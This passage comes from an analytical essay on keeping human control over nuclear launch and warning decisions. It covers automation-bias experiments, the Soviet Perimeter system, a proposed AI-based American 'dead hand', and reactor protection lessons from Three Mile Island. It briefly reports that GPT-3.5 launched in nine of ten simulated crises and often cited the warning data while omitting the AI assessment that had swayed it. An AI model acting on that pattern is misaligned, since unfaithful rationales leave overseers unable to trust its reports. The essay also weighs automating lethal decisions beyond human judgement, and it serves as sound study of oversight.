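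Tao may have found much more deference than the aircraft and targeting studies because the AI's four correct assessments in a row gave participants a reason to trust it, whereas the advice about aircraft was right only by chance. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for warning crews, improving the software will make its remaining errors harder for them to catch.

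### When a person makes the machine worse

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

A supervisor who catches many of a system's errors can still make the results less accurate by overruling it when it is right. Suppose software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A supervisor corrects 25 of its 50 errors but also overrules it in 38 of the cases it got right, or 4 per cent of them. Accuracy falls from 95 to 93.7 per cent. To improve on this software, a supervisor who catches half its errors must overrule it in less than 2.6 per cent of the cases it gets right.

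The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, so its averages do not describe current models. But as AI improves, it will more often outperform the person, which is when adding a person made results worse in those experiments. The recent military experiments do not show whether this is still true, because they compared groups of people or sources of advice and did not compare a person working with AI to the AI alone.

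Average accuracy is also the wrong target for nuclear warning, because a mistaken launch is so much worse than a needless delay. But the finding undercuts the idea that adding a person is a safeguard regardless of what that person knows or does.

### Training, explanations and forced engagement

Tao's result suggests that letting crews see the software fail during training would be an easy remedy. One failure brought the launch rate back to roughly that of people with no AI. But the final crisis included only a false warning, so people who had learned to ignore the AI would have done as well as people who had learned to check it. A better test would add a true warning that is hard to confirm and count how many people wrongly dismiss it.

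Bainbridge was cautious about simulators because they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. This criticism applies directly to nuclear crews, who drill set procedures. The procedures prevent crews from improvising with nuclear weapons, but a crew that has practised nothing else may not know what to do when the software fails in a way the checklist does not cover.

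Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, they made people more willing to accept the AI's information and, according to the researchers, more thoughtful in assessing it. Greater acceptance helps only when the recommendation is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people verify an output independently worked best.

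An explanation is more useful if it includes source data that an officer can check, because a written rationale may be false. Tao also gave the nuclear scenarios to GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated language model. It launched in nine of ten runs when it received the AI's alarming assessment and in none without it. In five of those nine launches, it cited the warning data as its reason and did not mention the assessment.

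The remaining remedy is to keep people doing some of the work themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, examined arrangements between manual control and full automation. Thirty people performed a simulated control task during which the automation sometimes failed. Letting the machine carry out the actions helped most in normal conditions, but people then recovered less well when the automation failed.

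Giving people more to do is not enough, since some operators filled in logs without reading them. Bainbridge also describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

A warning centre could do something similar by having analysts assess some routine launches from separate sensor data before they see the software's answer. In both aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before receiving advice, which may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so this is a guess. The exercise would take time, so it suits space launches and missile tests better than an apparent attack, which analysts have only three minutes to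 assess.

### Whether nuclear crews would behave the same way

Nuclear crews differ from the people in most of these studies in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. Tao thinks high stakes might make real decision-makers more careful, and that senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure impair judgement, real systems would analyse far more than 25 indicators, and crews might have years of good experience with the software instead of four successful predictions.

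Selection and drill probably help with simple errors. The best evidence is the study of cadets, though they were students identifying aircraft for a little course credit. Drill also makes people follow procedure, and testing individual crew members would miss errors caused by the procedure itself. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a procedure calls for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the organisation and not from any individual's bias.

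The vigilance studies apply only partly to early-warning crews. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, calls analyzing early-warning data mentally taxing and boring, and sees this as a reason to hand some of it to AI. But the equipment alerts crews to a possible launch, so they don't have to spot a faint mark after hours of watching an empty screen. Crews are more exposed to faults that produce no alert, and to having to work out the situation from scratch when an alert comes.

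Evidence from aviation also applies only loosely to nuclear warning crews. Pilots learn on every flight whether they handled the aircraft well. Warning crews get such feedback on satellite launches and missile tests, but never on a nuclear attack.

McDonnell and colleagues list misplaced trust, unskilled use and fading skills among the nuclear risks of AI, but they relied on existing literature and expert workshops and took no measurements of crews. The European Leadership Network (2026) tested a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted inputs, using a group of younger specialists that included military advisers. Testing real warning crews would require military cooperation, and the most useful study would follow the same people for years, before and after new software arrived.

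A study of crews who only monitor should count how often they still make their own judgements. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, software that resolved nine in ten ambiguous events would leave a warning centre with about one conference every five weeks, and each officer would take part in only a fraction of them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

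## Automatic retaliation and orders given in advance

Nuclear planners have deliberately taken people out of the loop so that their country could retaliate even if the first warheads killed its leaders. The leader gives the order before any attack, and a machine or a military commander carries it out if certain conditions arise.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

The best-known machine of this kind is Perimeter, which Soviet officers also called the Dead Hand. Its planners feared that a sudden American strike on Moscow would leave thousands of Soviet missiles intact but nobody able to launch them. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, got the troubled system working, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to David Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012).

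In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter to piece together how it would work. In a crisis, the General Staff, the top military command, would activate the system by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station's equipment would then watch for nearby nuclear explosions and monitor the link to the General Staff.

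In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a Soviet system with sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If the sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system would check its link to the leadership. If the link worked, the leaders could still decide whether to launch. If it was down, the system would treat the leaders as dead and pass launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker.

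The station would then compose a launch order with the unlock codes and send it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would launch without any action by their crews. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test of this relay. A command rocket passed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

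Perimeter was semi-automatic because people had to switch it on and officers in the bunker had some part in the launch, but accounts differ on how large a part. Hoffman writes that a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Blair describes a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the system ran automatically. The officers could refuse for reasons of their own in Hoffman's version, but had less room for judgment in Blair's. Yarynich supplied information to both writers, so the points they agree on are less well confirmed than they seem.

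Former Soviet officials disagreed even more sharply in interviews for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin said that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

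Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he had designed the sensor trigger with his staff, told Hines that it "was never realized". He said the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Danilevich, said the Soviets had considered automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the trigger existed but was only for crises.

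The command rockets certainly existed, and the interviews describe a way to launch them manually. The fully automatic trigger is much less certain. Surikov had little reason to invent a story about his own design being rejected, but the records of his and Korobushin's interviews are summaries based on notes, and both men were recalling secret work from years before.

Russia has kept the system. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that General Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) report in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that a former commander, Viktor Yesin, later described it as improved and working. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that AI software now forms its core, but writes that its capabilities are unknown. Nobody outside Russia can therefore say with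 confidence whether the officers in the bunker still decide whether to launch.

Soviet designers also removed people from early warning. Ryabikhin recounts that they had planned a visual channel through which operators would help assess an attack, but later eliminated it. The designers argued that leading specialists wrote and repeatedly tested the software, whereas an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. The operator could still dispute a warning over a separate line, but the official threat level rose automatically. The designers' reasoning is sound for events that the specialists foresaw, but they probably did not foresee the cause of Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

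### Authority given to commanders

A leader can also give the advance order to people. Under pre-delegation, the leader authorizes commanders, before a war begins, to use nuclear weapons if stated conditions arise. Blair writes that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The conditions resembled Perimeter's: loss of contact with national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In 1993 he presumed, without offering evidence, that the arrangements were still in force.

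Unlike a sensor trigger, a commander with this authority might learn that an explosion was an accident, hear on another channel that the president had survived, choose a smaller response or refuse to fire. That freedom also lets the commander fire without good reason, a danger that Schwartz and Horowitz note in discussing delegation. Blair adds that the Russian and American militaries already held all the codes for an all-out attack, so the presidents' codes were not the physical barrier that most people imagined.

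Automation could appeal to a leader who distrusts their officers, because it can concentrate the power to launch, whereas pre-delegation spreads that power among more people. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

### Why a sure response might prevent war

Supporters of automatic retaliation want to convince an enemy that killing the leadership would achieve nothing. A simple model shows when that matters. Suppose a leader believes that, without a first strike, the other side will attack with probability q. Suppose also that the other side would retaliate against a first strike with probability r, and that the damage D would be the same in either case. Striking first then looks better if

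r × D < q × D, or simply r < q

In calm times q might be 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter. In a severe crisis q might reach 50 per cent. A leader who thought that destroying the enemy's command posts would cut the chance of retaliation to 40 per cent would then have a reason to strike. An automatic system that raised the chance to 95 per cent would remove that reason. Such systems are therefore most useful in the worst crises, when a mistaken trigger is also most dangerous.

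If a crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of an enemy first strike and an automatic retaliation system halves it, the system prevents war in one such crisis out of 200. It does more harm than good if its chance of launching by mistake during that crisis is above 0.5 per cent, assuming both wars would be equally bad. Nobody has the data to estimate either probability well.

Assured retaliation could also spare a leader from having to decide within minutes. Korobushin said that Soviet radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and that the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. A leader who waited for the radar would have had a little under 13 minutes to decide whether to launch. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet officials doubted their forces could absorb an attack and still respond, and so preferred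 to strike first. A leader who trusted Perimeter could have let the deadline pass, expecting retaliation to follow if the attack proved real.

The Soviet Union kept the system secret. Yarynich later called this "utter stupidity", because a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. In the model, r is the attacker's estimate, so a secret system does not change it. But secrecy would not have removed the other benefit, since Soviet leaders knew that they could wait.

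### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, could leave a president at most six minutes to decide. They also considered better protection for retaliatory forces, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and deploying weapons close to adversaries to put those adversaries under the same time pressure.

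In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) describe how an automated nuclear response system would work. After an election, the new president would study a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would detect an attack and show the president the response closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response chosen for that scenario by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

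This proposal goes further than Perimeter, whose conditions include a nuclear explosion on home territory and a broken link to the leadership. The proposed American system could respond to incoming weapons before any had landed, while the president was alive and reachable. A false alarm without an explosion, such as those of 1979 and 1980, would not meet Perimeter's conditions but could meet the American system's.

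O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ICBMs over long distances, so they give leaders more warning, and a nuclear torpedo cannot reach the bomber and missile command in Nebraska. He conceded that submarines with cruise missiles threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades. His answer weakens the claim that there is a new emergency, though a leader killed by an older missile still could not order retaliation.

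O'Brien's objection about data is harder to answer. Before a crisis, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and communication links. A system that halts when its data become unclear would stop working when it was most needed, but if it continued, it might respond to an attack that never happened.

As a safeguard, the 2024 version requires several algorithms of different design to agree at each step before data move forward, and people intervene if they do not. This would catch many faults in a single program, but it would not help if every algorithm received the same false data, as could have happened with the simulated attack of November 1979. Lowther and McGiffin would keep the two-sensor rule, which would probably have exposed that error if the software received the sensor readings directly. But people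 would have to resolve the hardest cases, those on which the algorithms disagreed, with even less time than now.

They also point out that about three dozen American accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 caused no nuclear explosion, thanks to redundant safety features. The comparison is weak because safety features on a bomb prevent an explosion when something goes wrong, whereas automatic retaliation has to produce a launch after a great deal has gone wrong.

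Their best point is that presidents do not take part in regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face the choice for the first time during an attack. Studying scenarios in peacetime would help, and it does not require automatic mode. O'Brien proposes other ways to keep control, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions that a submarine captain opens if the government appears to have been destroyed. He also objects that nobody can hold a computer accountable for deciding to kill millions of people.

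### Making a threat harder to withdraw

Automation could also help a state threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the country making it would suffer terrible retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that such a country could still make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by raising the risk of a war it would never choose. He imagined two mountaineers roped together, neither of whom would deliberately jump. One who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely and may frighten the other into giving in.

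A related tactic is to remove one's own ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system might work in the same way, because it would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account. Keeping a secret off switch makes the threat less believable, but having none makes it more dangerous.

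Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Participants first read a warning from President Putin that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. It did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. About half the participants were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. The second group also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

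In the first study, of 800 British adults in September 2023, an explicit threat of either type was more effective than the vague warning. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35 per cent after the vague warning, and support for crossing it was 45 per cent rather than 54 per cent. Participants put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent when the decision was his.

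Participants in the automated group had read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin, and repeated the study with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its extra effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

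The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Each read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
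| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one Putin controlled, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when facing it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study tested neither explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the results as showing that automation made the threats more credible, which is true of both public samples but not of the MPs.

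The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at only 39 per cent, even after reading that the system was on and would launch automatically. Many evidently doubted that Russia had given up control. A real government would probably doubt it more, since no intelligence agency could be sure that there was no hidden override. The experiments also concern a threat made to support an invasion, so they provide little evidence on whether an American dead hand would deter a nuclear first strike.

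The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour significantly higher defence spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. An automated threat did not cause a significantly larger backlash than one under Putin's control, perhaps because opinion could not shift much further. In the first study, however, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 percentage points. A government trying to frighten its opponent might count that as a success. It might also gain concessions at once, while the opponent's extra weapons would take years to arrive.

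Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the target could weaken such threats by publicly declaring that it will not back down, though they recognise that this risks escalation. If the target then automated its own response to make that declaration believable, neither side would be able to back down.

### What the leader decides and what nobody decides

A leader who gives an order in advance makes real choices, but arrangements for carrying out such orders differ greatly in what they leave for someone to judge at the time.

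| Arrangement | What the leader decides beforehand | What triggers the response | Who can judge the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with duty officers | When to activate it; massive retaliation | Nuclear explosion and a dead link to the leadership | A few officers in a bunker |
| Perimeter with a sensor trigger | The same | The same | Nobody |
| Pre-delegation | Who may act, and under what conditions | A commander's finding that the conditions hold | The commander |
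| American proposal in automatic mode | A response to each scenario; when to switch modes | Software's match between an attack and a scenario | Nobody, if the algorithms agree |

When no person judges the event, nobody asks whether an explosion was an attack or an accident, or which country was responsible. Nor does anyone ask whether the real attack differs in some important way from the closest planned scenario, or whether killing millions of people in return would still serve any purpose. Engineers answer some of these questions in advance when they choose sensors and thresholds, perhaps without the leader knowing.

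Under the American proposal, the president would choose a response in advance, with more time and better advice than during an attack. The president would therefore have considerable control over the policy, but none over how it was applied to a particular event unless there was time to switch back to manual mode. Because Perimeter checks the link to the leadership, leaders can revoke the advance order as long as the link works. If the link fails, even a living leader can no longer revoke the order, and the decision passes to the duty officers. They would have little evidence beyond the readings that caused the decision to pass to them, so they might have almost no effective control despite having full formal control.

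Much therefore depends on the decision to switch such a system on. A chapter on Russian command and control, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, explains that plans assume a serious crisis would come first, with time to put the command systems on high alert. Leaders might have hours or days to decide. But a system reserved for crises could still stay on for years, depending on what counts as a crisis. In the interview where Korobushin offered the crisis-only limit as reassurance, Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, added that his department had regarded the whole of the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period".

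## Nuclear reactors that act before their operators

Power reactors have also long been designed to shut down automatically, without an operator's approval, when certain measurements pass a fixed limit. Few critics of automatic nuclear retaliation would want to require that approval.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from split atoms go on to split others. Control rods absorb neutrons, so dropping them into the core stops the reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

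*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one common design. The system can shut down the reactor for any of ten reasons, such as excessive power, low coolant flow or a low water level in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. Engineers set a limit for each. The power limit is about ten percentage points above the reactor's current power, up to a maximum of 106.5 per cent of full power. It falls automatically when power drops, but operators have to press a button to raise it.

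Four separate channels, each with its own sensors, compare their readings with the limits. The reactor trips if two of the four detect the same problem. In the manual's example, a steam generator slowly leaks steam into the building around the reactor. Channel A detects high pressure in the building, and channel C then detects low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because these are different problems. It trips when channel D also detects low pressure in the steam generator.

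Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the protection system cuts power to the magnets, and the rods fall without a motor. They also fall if the whole protection system loses power.

The manual explains why there are four channels. A single sensor might fail and miss a real problem. With two sensors, either of which can trip the reactor, one faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree solves both problems, except when a channel is out of service for testing. With a fourth channel, staff can test one and still have two-out-of-three voting among the rest.

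Suppose that each channel misses 1 per cent of real problems and, over some fixed period, has a 1 per cent chance of a false signal. If the channels fail independently, two-out-of-four voting misses a real problem only when at least three channels fail:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or about 1 in 250,000

The same calculation for other voting rules gives these results:

| Channels needed for a trip | Real problems missed | False trips |
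|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| Three of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

With two-out-of-four voting, a false trip is about 150 times as likely as a missed problem. That suits a reactor, where a false trip costs money and a missed problem could melt the core. Requiring three out of four votes swaps the two probabilities, which would suit a system where false trips are the greater concern.

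Shared faults invalidate this arithmetic, as they do for missile warning. If a single fault disabled all four channels on one occasion in 10,000, the system would miss about 26 times as many problems. One precaution is to give the protection system different sensors from those used to control the reactor in normal operation, so that a control fault cannot also stop the protection system from detecting a problem.

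### Why operators get half an hour

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of what the reactor produced before the trip. This heat can melt the core, so emergency pumps also start automatically.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects these systems to work without human help for about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR's guide for its inspectors, says this is because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a correctly working system that the plant still needs.

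ONR's figure is a design rule, meant to make engineers install enough cooling water and large enough pumps. ONR did not get it by measuring how long operators take. If analysis shows that operators would need 40 minutes to understand a fault, the designer has to allow 40.

Western European regulators use the same period but count from the event that starts the accident, whereas ONR counts from when the operators are told. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. These periods apply to accidents that engineers plan for when they design a plant. For worse accidents, ONR asks for realistic estimates of what operators could do and advises inspectors to treat those estimates with caution.

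The United States has no single figure for how much time operators must have to act. The NRC judges manual actions case by case, often with the help of an industry standard on response times, but its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) rules out substituting them for the automatic protection of safety limits. The notice also describes a dispute at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The owner had changed a procedure for switching the emergency cooling to another source of water, and assumed that staff would have 11.3 minutes to do it after a small leak. The NRC objected that the owner had too little evidence for the case that left the least time, in which a valve failed to close, a failure the plant's simulator could not reproduce.

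The NRC had considered automating more of these actions. Its 1982 analysis, described in *Item B-17*, assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 attempts, while trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first phase and once in 1,000 later. The NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties in the analysis. In 2000 the staff closed the question without new requirements, largely because operators by then had better training and procedures, most of which were introduced after an accident in which operators had overridden a working safety system.

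### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Less heat could leave the reactor, so pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the protection system shut down the reactor.

The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve's electric power had gone off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut.

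Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

He did this because he thought the system had too much water. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level above the core, since the reactor vessel was always full in normal running. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. They had learned in training never to let it fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. But water in the reactor had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the tank, so the tank's level rose while the reactor lost water.

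More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave no useful information. A hot drainpipe should have revealed the open valve. The pipe reached 285°F, and the procedures treated 200°F as a warning sign. But the crew discounted the reading because a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200°F before the accident.

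The operators later turned off the main coolant pumps too, because the pumps were shaking violently. Part of the core melted. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6.22 a.m., but the emergency pumps didn't resume full flow for almost another hour. The NRC found that the small release of radioactive material had no detectable health effects.

If the crew had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would probably have been minor. But automation could not have solved everything, because someone had to close the backup valve by hand, and the automatic pumps that should have supplied the steam generators were pumping against valves that people had probably left closed after a test. Other automatic pumps were moving slightly radioactive water out of the reactor building. An operator who did not know where the water came from recommended stopping them, and the crew did so 39 minutes into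 the accident. A ban on overriding automatic systems would have prevented the disastrous decision to stop the emergency pumps, but it would also have prevented this sensible one.

The NRC's response was narrower. A week after the accident, its *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) told owners of reactors from the same manufacturer to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. The emergency pumps had to stay on until either other pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes, or the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators could not maintain that margin, they had to turn the pumps back on. They could still override the automatic systems, but only after measurements showed that doing so was safe, and they could no longer rely on the pressurizer level alone.

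The NRC also required owners to review the design of their control rooms and install a safety parameter display, as its *Task I.D* records. This display brings together the most important measurements so that operators can quickly tell whether the plant is safe. New emergency procedures started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so a crew could protect the core before knowing what had gone wrong. Simulators had to reproduce the actual control room and small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island, which the crew there had never faced in training.

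### What AI adds

Most AI in nuclear plants does more modest work than the protection system. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) lists uses such as analysing equipment performance and planning maintenance. *Human-Centered and Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, describes AI that helps staff manage their work.

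Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID software uses a physics-based virtual copy of plant systems to find faulty sensors and cooling failures in real time. Argonne has tested it successfully in an experimental facility, according to KOTA Radio's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing*. At Three Mile Island, such software might have identified the combination of rising pressurizer level and falling pressure as a sign that the coolant was boiling. A program trained only on records of normal operation might have misinterpreted the combination as the crew did, because it would have been absent from the program's training data, as it was from the crew's experience.

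Some engineers want software to run reactors as well as watch them. The Idaho paper cites work from 2024 on autonomous control of a microreactor, a very small unit that could supply a remote site where a full crew would be expensive. The new American licensing rules in *10 CFR Part 53* have a category for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", reactors that can limit an accident without operator help. The rules still provide for licensed operators at these plants.

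In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC set out provisional levels of autonomy and suggested that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

| NRC level | Division of work | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Not applicable |
| 1: insight | AI assists with work that does not affect safety or control | In the loop |
| 2: collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety; a person checks them and acts | In the loop |
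| 3: operation | AI decides and acts under human supervision | On the loop |
| 4: fully autonomous | AI operates and adapts without relying on supervision | Out of the loop |

A traditional protection system shuts down the reactor without an operator's approval, but it is at level 0 because the scale measures the autonomy of AI, and the relays in the NRC's training manual contain no AI. For decades, regulators have accepted machines that act alone, provided that engineers can say exactly what those machines will do, which is harder with AI.

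In a 2026 report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators, plant operators and AI specialists worked through the case of an imaginary plant that used AI to spot anomalies in live data. They concluded that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where the consequences for safety are serious, according to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. A plant would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that one failure does not cause an accident. The AI system's developers would also have to show that their data were accurate and representative.

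Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes safeguards for an invented case. Strict limits would stop the AI from working in conditions outside its training, and fixed rules or a physical model would check its output. The experts who took part were especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its safety limits, and they worried that staff would lose skills. The report records their judgement, so it does not show how well the safeguards work.

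British regulators sounded more optimistic after a similar exercise. ONR (2026) concluded that the industry could safely pursue more uses of AI under existing rules. The two findings are compatible because those rules already require independent barriers, which let a plant tolerate some mistakes by its AI.

### What carries over to nuclear warning

ONR's rule would not let a reactor designer rely on operators at any point in the half hour or so that a Russian missile takes to arrive. A president has about seven of those minutes to make a harder decision, without regular practice. The evidence that seven minutes is enough would not meet the standard the NRC applied at Salem.

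Reactor engineers deal with such deadlines by automating the response. They can do this because they know the safe state in advance. Whatever has gone wrong, the reactor should stop and the core should stay cool. The protection system can act without a correct diagnosis, and a needless shutdown does little harm.

Launching missiles has no such advantage. It does not stop the warheads already on their way, and if the alarm is false, it starts a nuclear war. The closest thing to a safe state is holding fire while keeping the ability to respond later.

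A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but three melted down when a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Similarly, a country that holds fire needs submarines that can survive an attack, living leaders and a working link between them. A country without survivable forces may not regard waiting as safe, and some ways of protecting forces, such as starting bomber engines, can alarm an adversary.

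The reactor's design still offers a useful principle: a failure should lead to the safe state. A permissive action link follows this principle, because a weapon stays locked unless someone enters the code. Perimeter does the opposite, since losing contact with the leadership moves it closer to a launch. The voting rule should also depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. A two-out-of-four rule favours action, which suits a shutdown, but a system that could contribute to a launch should require more agreement, even if it then misses more real attacks.

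Engineers can test a reactor's limits against the known strength of its pipes and fuel. While the reactor runs, staff can feed an artificial signal into one channel of the protection system and check that it responds at the right point. Real events also test these systems, which have to handle incidents that the NRC expects at least once in a plant's life, such as a loss of outside power. Only part of nuclear warning can be tested in these ways. Missile tests and space launches show whether a sensor can detect a rocket, but no sensor measures a government's intention to attack. In 1995 the Russian radars correctly detected a real rocket, and the mistake was about its purpose.

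The absence of an adversary is the condition that most clearly fails to carry over from reactors to nuclear weapons. An enemy planning a nuclear attack would study the warning sensors and change its behaviour to deceive them. Saboteurs, hackers and armies can threaten reactors too, and plants need separate protection against them, but the physical processes that reactor sensors measure do not adapt to avoid detection. Even automation that only prevented launches would be a target. If software blocked retaliation whenever the sensors disagreed, an attacker would try to make them disagree, whereas a faked alarm at a reactor would usually cause only an expensive shutdown.

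The crane driver described in ONR's guide is a better model for the president than the automatic trip. ONR accepts that the driver may be able to respond to a fault in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already engaged in the task, the faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop. In the first minutes of an alarm, a president who had ruled out launching on warning would have the similarly simple task of waiting, and could use the time to find out what was happening. The drawback would be the weaker deterrence that Chambers and colleagues warned of.

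## What human control can mean without real-time intervention

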